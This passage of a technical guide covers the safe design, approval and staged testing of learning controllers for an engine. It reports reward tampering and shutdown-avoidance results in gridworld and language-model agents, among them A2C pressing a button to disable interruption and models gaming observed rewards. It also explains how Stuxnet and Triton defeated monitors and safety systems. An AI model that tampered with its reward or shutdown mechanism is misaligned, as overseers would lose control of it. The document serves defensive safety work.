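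In the shutdown task, the direct route to the goal crossed a cell that had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disabled this interruption, and A2C learned to press it. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as theory predicted, but only because the researchers had adjusted it to learn from the action the interruption imposed rather than the action Rainbow had proposed.

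*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave the same tasks to four language models as text, without explaining their purpose. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of plants actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently did not use the bucket. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with using the bucket, but it may not have been cheating deliberately if it didn't know it should be watering plants.

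On the shutdown task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score, 41.27, but its written reasoning misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect. A controller that leaves its shutdown mechanism alone in one test may therefore behave differently if it identifies the mechanism correctly. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on these two tasks, so their results do not show whether training makes tampering more common.

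A warning signal separate from the reward seems to help. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models attempt a task, review the results and rewrite their own instructions. Some models received only their reward, while others also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. In the shutdown task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a 12-step route past the button when it received only the reward. With warnings, it learned to take the 8-step route and leave the button alone, even when half of all harmless steps produced false warnings. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference on this task. In another task, receiving only the reward led Claude to abandon a safe route for one that exploited the score.

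Gallego's warnings came from the true safety measure, never missed a dangerous step and were beyond the model's control. An engine has no such perfect source. The nearest equivalent is the alarm from the second speed sensor. A controller might settle just below the alarm's threshold, which is a reason to use the alarm for checking a language model's work and not for continuous training.

### Whether an engine controller could tamper by itself

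For most controllers, access matters more than motive, because they have no means of tampering. A governor, or a small network that outputs only a torque command, cannot edit a file. Everitt and colleagues said that the reinforcement learners of their time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. The gridworld results also support this view of access, because A2C and Rainbow were only maximising their score and tampered because a cell within reach raised it.

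But designers can give a controller access to its objective or sensors without noticing. The calibration factor in the engine example was included to make maintenance easier. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run new code inside the game through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. Similarly, a controller may be able to distort an engine's speed reading using only the torque command. One overspeed device described earlier began to miss pulses at high speed, so a controller scored on such a sensor might learn to reduce its penalty by running the engine fast enough.

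Motive matters more when a language model tunes the engine, since it may be able to open files, change settings and write code. One Anthropic model described earlier became willing to tamper with its own reward function after training on tasks where it could cheat. A model like that might look for access that nobody had listed. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

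Reviewers should therefore start with what the controller can change, whatever they believe about motive. They should take the list of the controller's actions from the loophole search and add every file, calibration and setting that its outputs can change, directly or indirectly. This list also shows what an outsider could change after taking over the controller.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Outsiders have already attacked both rotor speeds and safety systems. The Stuxnet malware targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that a 2009 version raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes. That increase would have raised rotor stress by 80 per cent. About a month later, the malware slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then sped them up again.

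Any screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the normal value, because it took its figures from the controller that the malware had altered. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the malware also switched off the drives' own warnings and safety controls. The only way for staff to check the speed without relying on the controller would have been to listen, and Langner suggests that they could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

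The plant had a separate protection system that isolated centrifuges when they vibrated, and the speed attack did not interfere with it. An earlier version of Stuxnet had attacked that system instead, raising the gas pressure while feeding operators and alarm software recordings of normal readings. So a separate system gives little protection if an attacker can reach it too. Stuxnet reached the plant's control systems even though they had no internet connection.

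How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which is consistent with an attack, but these machines often broke without one. Albright and colleagues could not establish whether independent safety systems had intervened. They also calculated that 15 minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach the highest speed commanded.

In June and August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The malware altered the software in the controllers' working memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety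 system, so they could have stopped it from responding to a real emergency.

The plant shut down safely because the malware contained bugs. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye, which found that the shutdown began when a check comparing the application code on redundant processors failed. The check was valuable, but it can't detect a change that an attacker makes identically to every copy. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* adds that the safety controller was connected to the operations network, against best practice, and that someone had left its physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

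On the example engine, the display and the alarms need a speed signal that does not pass through the controller, and the trip needs its own network. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that false sensor readings can make a system adjust itself in damaging ways. An outsider who can reach one sensor might therefore retune the controller without touching its software. The controller should stop adapting whenever its sensors disagree, and the engine should switch to the fallback if the disagreement persists.

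### Protecting the stored copies

Designers can combine several measures to protect the objective and the limits, since each has a gap that another can cover.

| Measure | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only storage | Prevents changes to the stored copy | Changes to the working copy in memory |
| Signed storage | Rejects a file that the key holder did not sign | A bad file that the key holder signed |
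| Separate scoring processor | Keeps the formula where the controller cannot write | False readings sent to that processor |
| Physical write switch | Blocks reprogramming until someone turns a key on site | Changes made while the key is turned |
| Comparison with a reference copy | Reveals a change afterwards | Damage done before the next comparison |

A digital signature is a number calculated from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the file makes the check fail. The private key should stay off the plant's network. The signed file also needs a version number, or an attacker could restore an old file whose signature is still valid. The limit logic should also check its working copy regularly, because a signature checked only at start-up would not reveal a change like Triton's, which affected software already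 in memory.

A separate scoring processor matters most for a controller that learns in service. The processor reads the meters, calculates V and sends the controller only the result. The link should carry data only from the processor to the controller, so that nothing the controller sends can reach the formula. The processor also needs its own connection to the meters, because a score based on readings passed on by the controller is no safer than one the controller calculates itself.

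A write switch is simple and effective as long as people turn it back after programming. The FBI advises plants to audit the physical keys, lock the safety controllers in cabinets and display an alarm whenever a key is in the programming position. It also recommends one-way gateways for any program that needs data from the safety system, and engineering computers that never connect to another network. For the engine, these precautions should protect the trip first and then the filter's limit.

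Whoever compares the settings with the reference copy should read them through a separate device, because a comparison made on the usual engineering computer could report a false match. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how Stuxnet modified the code on industrial controllers and hid the changes from the equipment's operators. Comparing the settings also cannot prevent a fast overspeed, because the engine can reach its shutdown speed in under a second. Even a comparison every minute would come too late, and the trip would have to stop the engine.

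Insiders are harder to guard against because they may hold the keys. Leike and colleagues cite the diesel emissions scandal, in which some cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. An insider could likewise correct an engine's settings before each scheduled inspection and change them back afterwards. The person who compares the copies should therefore not be able to change them, and the reference copy should contain only changes that the responsible people have approved. Inspections should come at random times, and the inspector should bring a separate instrument to measure the shaft's speed.

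## Deciding who may change a limit, and on what evidence

Write switches and signed files keep a limit at its approved value, even if that value is a bad one. Someone will eventually want to change the 1.05 chosen for the example engine. The owner needs to decide beforehand who can approve a change and what evidence they must see first.

### What human control can mean on a fast machine

Suppliers often promise that an adaptive controller will stay under human control, but an operator can't approve each torque command on this engine, because a loss of load takes the rotor from rated speed to its shutdown speed in 0.3 seconds. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, issued guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in industrial control. They warn that where AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators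 become aware of it. People can still control the bounds within which the controller acts, and that depends on who can write to each setting.

| Setting | Adaptive controller | Operator on shift | Who must agree to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor gain, between 30 and 100 | Changes it freely | May freeze it | Nobody |
| The 30 to 100 range itself | No access | No access | Control engineer and safety engineer |
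| Operating limit, 1.05 | May read it | May lower it | Safety engineer and the rotor's maker |
| Trip setting, 1.10 | No access | May stop the engine by hand | The same two, after a timed test of the whole trip |
| Bypass of one trip circuit | No access | May ask for it | Safety engineer on duty, for a few hours |

Each job in the last column belongs to a named person with a named deputy. Lowering the limit is deliberately easier than raising it, since an operator who hears a strange noise should not have to wait for a signature. (If the engine drives something that needs a minimum speed, the operator's freedom stops there.)

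Anyone who wants to raise a limit has to supply a reason, a hazard review, a test result and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a limit raised for one busy week tends to stay raised. When the date arrives, the limit logic automatically returns to 1.05. If the engine is running at 1.07 then, the safety filter holds torque slightly below the load, and the speed comes within 0.001 of the old limit in about 1.5 seconds. Even a change meant to be permanent should lapse after a year or so unless someone renews it, because by then the rotor and valves have aged.

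A separate log of bypasses should record who disabled which protection and why, what protects the engine in the meantime, and when the protection was restored. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, a change made by a language model through an engineer's account would look like the engineer's own.

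### A request to raise the limit from 1.05 to 1.07

Suppose orders are high and the production manager asks for a limit of 1.07. The manager has to show what the change is worth, and the safety engineer has to show how it affects each layer of protection. For the comparison, assume that the engine runs at its limit for 8,000 hours a year with a load of 0.8, that the load disconnects six times a year, and that the fallback controller fails to cope with one disconnection in a hundred.

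| | Limit 1.05 | Limit 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Value per hour | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| Rotor stress above its rated value | 10% | 14% |
| Peak speed after the load disconnects, if the fallback works | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Times a year the engine reaches its trip speed | 0.06 | 6 |

The peak speeds come from the fallback's handover delay and valve closing time, which together add the equivalent of 0.15 seconds of acceleration. After a load loss of 0.8, the rotor's speed rises by 0.267 per second, so it climbs by 0.04. A rotor starting at 1.05 therefore peaks at 1.09, which is below the trip speed, but one starting at 1.07 reaches 1.11, which is not.

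The extra trips are mainly an economic loss, because the fallback is already closing the valve when they happen, and a destructive overspeed still requires both the fallback and the trip to fail. But if each trip stops the engine for 12 hours, the six extra trips lose about 5,900 units of value a year, while the higher speed earns about 5,200. Granting the request would therefore lose money even before counting wear. If the rotor's fatigue life falls with the tenth power of stress, a limit of 1.07 also shortens that life by almost a third.

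The manager might then suggest raising the trip to 1.12 to restore the margin. This is a separate request and much harder to justify. The safety engineer should refuse it because it would raise the worst peak after a full loss of load from 1.24, which is already above the usual allowance, to 1.26.

A narrower change would work, in which the safety engineer offers 1.07 for a 30-day trial at loads of 0.4 or less. At those loads, a disconnection from 1.07 takes the engine only to 1.09. The rotor's maker would have to confirm in writing that the rotor tolerates the stress and the added fatigue. The safety engineer, who should not report to the production manager, would sign the hazard review. A control engineer would turn the key and install the new value, and a fourth person would read it back with a separate device.

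The retest has to cover everything that relied on the old speed, as well as the filter and the handover. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unaltered edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the example of a learned model that estimates how close a person may safely stand to a machine. If somebody speeds the machine up, the estimates become wrong even though the sensor and the model haven't changed. The engine's vibration alarms may have the same weakness. If the engine drives a centrifugal pump, the pump's pressure also rises by about 4 per cent, so somebody needs to check the pipework.

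### What the official texts ask for

CISA and ASD's ACSC state in their guidance that "humans are responsible for functional safety", where functional safety means the physical safety of people and property that depends on control equipment working properly. They ask owners to set thresholds, for poor performance as well as danger, at which a plant returns to non-AI control. The engine's handover rule covers only danger, so its owner would have to add a threshold for poor performance, such as unexplained fuel use. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. They also tell buyers to negotiate contracts that let the operator switch AI features off.

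In their view, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because the models are unreliable and can produce plausible but false output. That reason will weaken if models become more dependable, but a better model still shouldn't approve a limit, because it can't be held responsible for the result as the safety engineer can. It could reasonably draft the hazard review or search old maintenance records for a person to check. This guidance isn't binding and gives no figures for the thresholds.

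IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, is closer to everyday engineering practice. It requires designers to keep the ordinary control system separate from the safety system unless they qualify the control system to the same standard. The owner must analyse the effect on safety and authorise the work before anyone modifies the safety system, and verify the result afterwards. If a plant keeps running with a safety function bypassed, other measures must make up for the lost protection. The request for 1.07 goes through much the same steps, although the operating limit is in a filter that many plants would class as ordinary control.

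ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI segregated well enough to have no effect. The engine's controller fits the draft's example of level C, a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, because it has this effect when it runs the engine closer to 1.10. A supplier might claim level D because the controller cannot write to the trip, but that does not remove the indirect effect.

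TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements; its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, as on the engine. BSI, the British body, reports that AI and functional-safety specialists are writing the series together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. Anyone who wants to cite the series in a contract should first check whether the relevant part has been published.

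The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the strictest text. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during any learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. The log of interventions and safety-software versions must stay available for five years after each upload.

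An owner who raises a limit may also take on new legal duties. Under the regulation, a change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protection, such as measures to ensure mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's obligations. If 1.07 needed a stronger casing, for example, the owner would probably take on these obligations, unless the rotor's maker had already planned for 1.07 at light load.

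These rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which reproduces the changes to date. An amendment of July 2026 removed machinery from the direct scope of the EU's AI Act. In exchange, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) had asked to delay the rules on software logs and protection against corruption because the supporting standards were not due until late 2026, but the July amendment did not include a delay.

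The ban on hazardous changes to settings does not depend on the AI requirements due in 2028, so a designer can rely on it now. Keeping learning out of the filter and the trip also has a practical benefit. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess the conformity of self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. A filter with fixed logic falls outside that category, even if the controller behind it learns.

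### The case against relying on people

The accident at Salem 2 gives reason to doubt an assumption all these texts make, that the responsible people will do their job. The accident involved no optimiser. People who understood the turbine disabled its mechanical trip to keep the plant running during a test, although two of the solenoid valves that backed up the trip had recently failed their own test.

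Habit can also gradually weaken review, since a signer who approves forty harmless requests in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect AI to make this worse, because false alarms tire and distract operators, and people who rely on automation lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An operator who has not governed the engine manually for two years is poorly equipped to judge whether 1.07 is reasonable.

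Naming a responsible person can also shift blame onto someone who had no real control. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The system gives no warning and leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility must rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. The engine's table of authority therefore lets the shift operator make the engine safer but not loosen anything.

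The pressure to produce would remain if the controller made the decision, because it is also built into V. The controller would raise the limit to 1.29 if it could. A production manager at least knows that a burst rotor can kill someone, and has to put any request to raise the limit in writing to a person who can refuse.

Owners can also build the procedure so that it depends less on judgement at a bad moment. Three rules would have helped at Salem:

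- **No bypass while the backup has failed its last test.** The bypass key can stay locked until someone records a pass, so nobody has to win an argument with a tired shift supervisor.
- **Reduced risk during a bypass.** The Machinery Regulation permits running with a protective device disabled only in a special mode, in which hazardous functions need sustained action on a control and conditions of reduced risk. A turbine at full power is hardly that.
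- **One circuit at a time.** With one of the engine's three speed circuits bypassed, the logic should let either of the other two trip the engine. If the logic still needs two votes, a single further failure is enough to miss an overspeed.

Habit is harder to prevent by design, but an owner can measure it. A few times a year, someone outside the review can submit a request with a deliberate flaw, such as a stress calculation for the wrong rotor, and see whether the signers catch it. If they miss it, the owner finds out without the flawed value ever reaching the engine.

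One accident can't show how often procedures of this kind succeed, because a refused request doesn't lead to an accident that someone would investigate. The argument for keeping people in charge of limits rests more on the weakness of the alternative than on people's record.

### When a fixed limit is itself the problem

A stronger objection is that no single number suits every condition. A limit of 1.05 keeps the peak after a disconnection at 1.09 when the load is 0.8, but at full load it lets the engine reach 1.10 and trip. Lowering the limit to 1.04 for all loads would prevent the trip but give up about 1 per cent of the engine's value at light load, where 1.07 is acceptable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 warns of this kind of waste. If simple limits are too tight, the AI component ends up imitating the limiter, and the owner gains nothing by installing it.

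A limit can follow conditions without anyone handing it to the controller. For the engine, the peak stays at 1.09 if the limit is

1.09 − (0.05 + T/2) · l/3

where l is the load, T is the valve's closing time in seconds and 0.05 is the handover delay. With T at 0.2, this gives 1.04 at full load, 1.05 at a load of 0.8 and 1.07 at 0.4. If wear slows the valve to 0.3 seconds, the limit at a load of 0.8 falls to about 1.037. The fixed limit would have stayed at 1.05, and the next disconnection at that load would have tripped the engine.

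The people in the table approve the formula once, with a ceiling of 1.07 from the rotor's maker. The adaptive controller cannot write to the formula, just as it cannot write to a fixed limit, but the measurements that feed the formula become safety measurements. If the load signal fails, the limit logic should default to full load. If the signal reads 0.4 when the load is really 0.8, the limit rises to 1.07 and a disconnection ends in a trip, which is expensive but leaves the rotor intact.

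Safety engineers can also let automation tighten a limit more freely than it loosens one. If a valve starts closing more slowly, the formula should lower the limit at once. If the valve seems to close faster, the timer may just be faulty, so the formula should never use a closing time shorter than the one the engineers last measured themselves.

CISA and ASD's ACSC go a little further and expect that, as operators' processes mature, software thresholds can move from fixed settings to anomaly detection. Anomaly detection suits the monitor that decides when to hand over to the fallback, since a mistaken handover does little harm, but it is a poor fit for the trip, because a detector trained on normal running has few real overspeeds in its training data. A limit that the system learns from its own measurements has the same shortage of evidence. Under the Machinery Regulation, the system's manufacturer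 would have to show that no limit the system could learn would be hazardous, and the simplest way to do that is to set a ceiling that only people can raise.

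## Testing the controller in stages and watching it in service

Tests have to show that the controller, the filter, the fallback and the trip work together. Little has been published about controllers that learn on a real engine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier cases. In one, the learner could adjust only one fuel-injection setting over a narrow range, so no separate safety mechanism was needed. In the paper's own trial, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, the learner controlled three settings, and a single bad command could damage the engine.

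### A learner on a real engine

The engine had a single half-litre cylinder and burned petrol and ethanol. It used homogeneous charge compression ignition, in which compression ignites the fuel without a spark. This mode is efficient and clean but hard to control, because some hot exhaust gas stays in the cylinder and affects the next combustion. A wrong command can cause a misfire or make the pressure rise fast enough to damage the engine. The researchers limited the pressure rise to 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation.

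Before each combustion, the learner read eight quantities, including the heat released in the previous combustion and the load now required. It then chose how long to inject each fuel and how much exhaust gas to keep. The learner ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A separate control unit checked its commands, calculated its reward and operated the engine, so the learner had no direct access to the reward formula or the safety monitor.

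The Raspberry Pi was not certain to respond in time. The researchers allowed it 9 milliseconds, which was enough for more than 99.9 per cent of cycles. But at 1,500 revolutions per minute the engine fires 45,000 times an hour, so up to 45 commands an hour could still arrive late, and the safety monitor on the control unit had to handle them.

Nobody knew the safe ranges, so a measuring program found them first. Starting from a stable setting, it moved outwards in small steps along fixed directions and turned back when the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. It kept separate boundaries for different kinds of cycle, because a command that is safe after one combustion may be unsafe after another. The measurements took 68,000 cycles, or about an hour and a half of running.

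During the trial, the monitor estimated the boundary for each command from the nearest measured directions. If a command lay outside the boundary, the monitor moved it towards the stable setting until it reached the boundary, and the learner lost reward based on how far outside the original command had been.

At first, the monitor had to replace many of the learner's commands. In one class of cycles, at a load target of 3 bar, 88.5 per cent of the commands the learner chose were outside the safe range after 2,000 cycles. This fell to 53.2 per cent after 12,500 cycles and 12.9 per cent after 27,000. The total reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which took roughly two hours including pauses.

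The trained policy followed the required load with a typical error of 0.1374 bar. A neural-network controller built from measurements of the same engine had a slightly lower error, 0.107 bar, but it broke the pressure limit in 330 cycles of the test run, compared with 19 for the trained policy. The neural-network controller could not take the limit into account, so the comparison does not show that a trained policy is safer than a conventional controller with a filter.

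The researchers set the monitor to let commands exceed the estimated boundary by up to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the distance from the stable setting to the end of a command's range. They did this because the measured limits were cautious and somewhat uncertain, and they wanted the learner to find the real boundary through small mistakes. In the first 1,000 cycles, this allowed minor pressure overshoots and made misfires more likely.

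Such a tolerance is reasonable where real damage begins only well beyond the limit. The example engine has almost no such margin, because a loss of load at 1.05 takes the rotor close to its shutdown speed even when the fallback works.

### What happened when the objective changed

The researchers then changed the objective by starting from the trained policy and adding a large reward for getting half the engine's energy from ethanol. To reach that share, the learner had to try combinations that the measuring program had never covered. The monitor had no boundaries for these combinations, so the researchers switched it off and relied on the remaining penalty for fast pressure rises and on smaller random variations in the commands.

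| Result in the test run | At the start | After 60,000 cycles | After 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in ethanol share | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typical error in load (bar) | 0.139 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| Cycles over the pressure limit | 159 | 64 | 4 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.4% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

The learner came close to the ethanol target, but its load error rose by 70 per cent. The reward weights allowed this trade-off, though an owner who cared more about load would have called the result a failure. Violations of the pressure limit fell, which is fair evidence that a penalty can work when its weight is high and the policy changes slowly.

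The 159 violations at the start are harder to interpret. The policy was supposed to be the one that had just finished its first training, which had broken the limit only 19 times in its earlier test. Bedei and colleagues do not explain the difference. The missing monitor may have let more violations through, or the two test runs may have differed in some other way. The researchers argue that switching the monitor off was feasible only because the learner had first acquired a safe policy with it on.

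The example engine's engineers should instead measure the new range first and keep the filter on throughout, because a new objective is likely to take the controller outside the range that anyone has tested. The research engine survived 159 cycles that exceeded its limit by an average of 0.74 bar per degree, but one large overspeed may destroy a rotor.

The trial covered one cylinder on a test bench, and each training run used only a few hours of engine time, so it could not show how the policy would perform after a year of wear. Every run used the same learning algorithm, so there is no evidence of what a stronger optimiser would have done with the same reward. Bedei and colleagues consider the prior measurements the main limitation. These measurements took more cycles than the training, and a machine with more settings to explore would probably need many more.

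### Giving the learner less to control

Another way to reduce the risk is not to let the learner control the dangerous quantity. Sanusi, Mills and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning for condition-based control of gas turbine engines*, did this for an airliner's engine. Thrust depends mainly on fuel flow, which they left to the conventional controller. The learner adjusted only the guide vanes that direct air into the compressor, and only in steady running, so that the two controllers would not disturb each other.

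Manufacturers normally set these vanes by a fixed schedule designed for a badly worn engine, which makes a newer engine burn more fuel than it needs. In simulations based on Rolls-Royce data, the learner saved about 0.6 per cent of fuel early in the engine's life, and the saving shrank as the engine approached that worn condition. Sanusi and colleagues cite a figure of about 150,000 dollars a year for each 1 per cent of cruise fuel saved on a four-engined aircraft, so 0.6 per cent would be worth about 90,000 dollars a year.

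A bad vane angle can bring the compressor close to a surge. The learner therefore had to choose angles that met separate safety limits, and the design assumed that the engine could measure how close it was to those limits. On the example engine, the owner could leave speed to the fixed governor and let the learner adjust only the cooling flow. The possible saving would be smaller, and the reviewers would still need to find out what too little cooling could do to the bearings.

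Aerospace engineers have been slow to go further. In their May 2026 conference paper, *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem describe the lack of theoretical safety guarantees as a "blocking point" for industrial use of learned flight protections. Their method infers safe limits from the conditions in which a learned model becomes uncertain, and they have tested it only in simulation.

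Engineers can also let the learner control the important quantity but restrict its choices. *Shifting Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Toward Training Directly in Transient Real-World Environment* (2021) applies this idea to the turbocharger of a diesel engine that Bedei and colleagues describe as real. The learner started from records of an earlier controller's behaviour and initially performed 74.6 per cent better than the same algorithm without those records. But the algorithm starts almost at random without them, so the figure does not show whether the learner improved on the earlier controller.

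The diesel design also had a shield, a kind of filter described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers calculate the shield in advance from the safety requirements and a simplified model of the machine. In one version, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step. This suits a learner that picks from a fixed set of actions, as the diesel one did. The Aachen monitor, by contrast, could handle any value of a command. The shield's guarantee depends very little on how the learner works, so engineers can keep the same shield when they upgrade the learner. They should still repeat the tests, because a better learner may spend more time at the edge of the permitted actions, where errors in the simplified model matter most.

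### Five stages of testing

All these designs need testing in an order that lets the first failures happen where they do no harm. The durations and pass marks below are illustrative, and the speeds apply to loads up to 0.8.

| Stage | What is real | What the controller commands | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | A simulated engine | 3,000 losses of load, with no speed above 1.09 |
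| Hardware in the loop | Control computer and steam valve | A simulated rotor, through the real valve | 300 losses of load, with no speed above 1.09 |
| Parallel running | The whole engine | Nothing | Two months, including five planned losses of load, with no unexplained unsafe command |
| Limited authority | The whole engine | A small correction to the governor's torque | Three months, with filter corrections steady or falling |
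| Full service | The whole engine | Torque, with speed held to 1.05 by the filter | Regular review for as long as the controller runs |

**Simulation.** Rare events should be tested in simulation because they seldom happen on the real engine. If the controller has a chance p of failing at each loss of load, its chance of passing N tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/N. Passing 3,000 tests in a row is therefore good evidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 losses of load. The real engine loses its load six times a year, so collecting the same evidence from it would take 500 years. But the result holds only for the conditions simulated, so the engineers should vary the load, the valve's speed, the fuel price and the sensor errors.

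The simulator can be a learned model. Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, recorded 85,000 cycles of a real engine under random commands and trained a neural network to imitate it. The network's errors on new data were below 4.6 per cent. They trained their control policies entirely in this simulator, with added noise to resemble real sensors, then ran them on the real engine without further learning. This keeps an untrained policy from exploring on the real engine, though the random commands used to collect the data also needed safe bounds.

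In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real control computer, and often real valves, to a simulated machine. Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, show why this stage is needed. They trained policies to control a diesel engine's exhaust-gas valve. In pure simulation, the best policy cut nitrogen oxides by 8 per cent and soot by 26 per cent compared with a simulated standard controller. A policy from the same training runs, moved to the hardware without retraining, cut nitrogen oxides by 23 per cent but raised soot by 30 per cent compared with the real standard controller.

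Further training on the hardware did not restore the balance, so the researchers had to change the weights in the reward. After that change and 32 more hours of training, soot was 6 per cent lower than with the real controller and nitrogen oxides were almost the same. Starting in simulation still saved time, because the whole process took 72 hours, while training from scratch on the hardware took 189. But changing the weights changes the objective, so if the example engine's designers had to change V at this stage, they would need to repeat the loophole search before continuing.

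The engineers should also introduce faults here by delaying the speed signal, freezing it, unplugging the learning computer and restarting the control unit in the middle of a loss of load. At a minute each, 300 losses of load take five hours. If the equipment passes them all, that is good evidence that it fails in fewer than one in 100 losses of load, the rate assumed earlier for the fallback.

In **parallel running**, the untested controller now receives live measurements from the engine and calculates commands, but the fixed governor still controls it. The engineers record every command that the filter would have changed. The NASA turbofan study used a similar arrangement, except that its fallback ran in the background, ready to take over.

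This stage cannot show small errors building up, because the engine never responds to the controller's commands. Suppose the load is 0.80 and the controller commands a torque of 0.82. That is close to the governor's 0.80, but if the controller were running the engine and kept commanding 0.82, the engine would go from rated speed to 1.05 in 7.5 seconds. The engineers should therefore feed the commands to a simulated rotor that starts from the real speed, and let it run for a minute at a time.

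Two months of parallel running would include one loss of load on average, with about a 37 per cent chance of none. The operators should therefore disconnect the load on purpose several times, starting from a low speed, with the governor in control.

**Limited authority.** The controller can now affect the engine, but only a little. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a real diesel control unit connected to a simulated car. The existing controller supplies most of each command, and the learner adds a small correction.

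On the example engine, the learner might change the governor's command by up to 0.15 of rated torque in either direction. With the governor's gain at 30, the lowest value permitted, the largest correction moves the steady speed by 0.15/30, or 0.005. If the engine loses its whole load while the learner is adding the full 0.15, the governor cuts the torque to zero at a speed of 1.038 instead of 1.033, assuming the valve responds instantly.

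Small corrections can still add up. Kampmeier and colleagues trained in rounds, and after each round they wrote the learner's corrections permanently into the controller's table of settings. By the fourth round, the target for air entering the engine had fallen to 60 per cent of its starting value in part of the table. If the example engine's owner did the same, ten corrections of 0.005 each would take the speed from 1.00 to 1.05. The bound should therefore apply to the total change from the original governor, as well as to the change in each round.

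For a controller that tunes gains, the permitted range can grow gradually. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) retuned a rotary drive by testing only settings that a statistical model predicted to be safe with high probability. Each test improved the model and could add new settings to the safe set. In simulation, this method never broke a limit, while a standard constrained search broke limits five times. The safe method found equally good settings but needed about twice as many trials, and it had to start with at least one known safe setting for every condition the machine might run under.

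**Full service.** The controller may now use its whole permitted range, and the filter, fallback and trip stay in place. Approval is easiest to maintain if the controller stops learning at this point, because the test results then still apply to the controller in use. Kampmeier and colleagues ended with an ordinary table of settings that an engineer can read, so the production control unit needs no neural network. If the controller keeps learning, every update needs the fixed behavioural tests described earlier. Engineers should restart testing in simulation if they change the objective or optimiser, and with hardware in the loop if they change a valve or the control computer.

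### Four signs to watch in service

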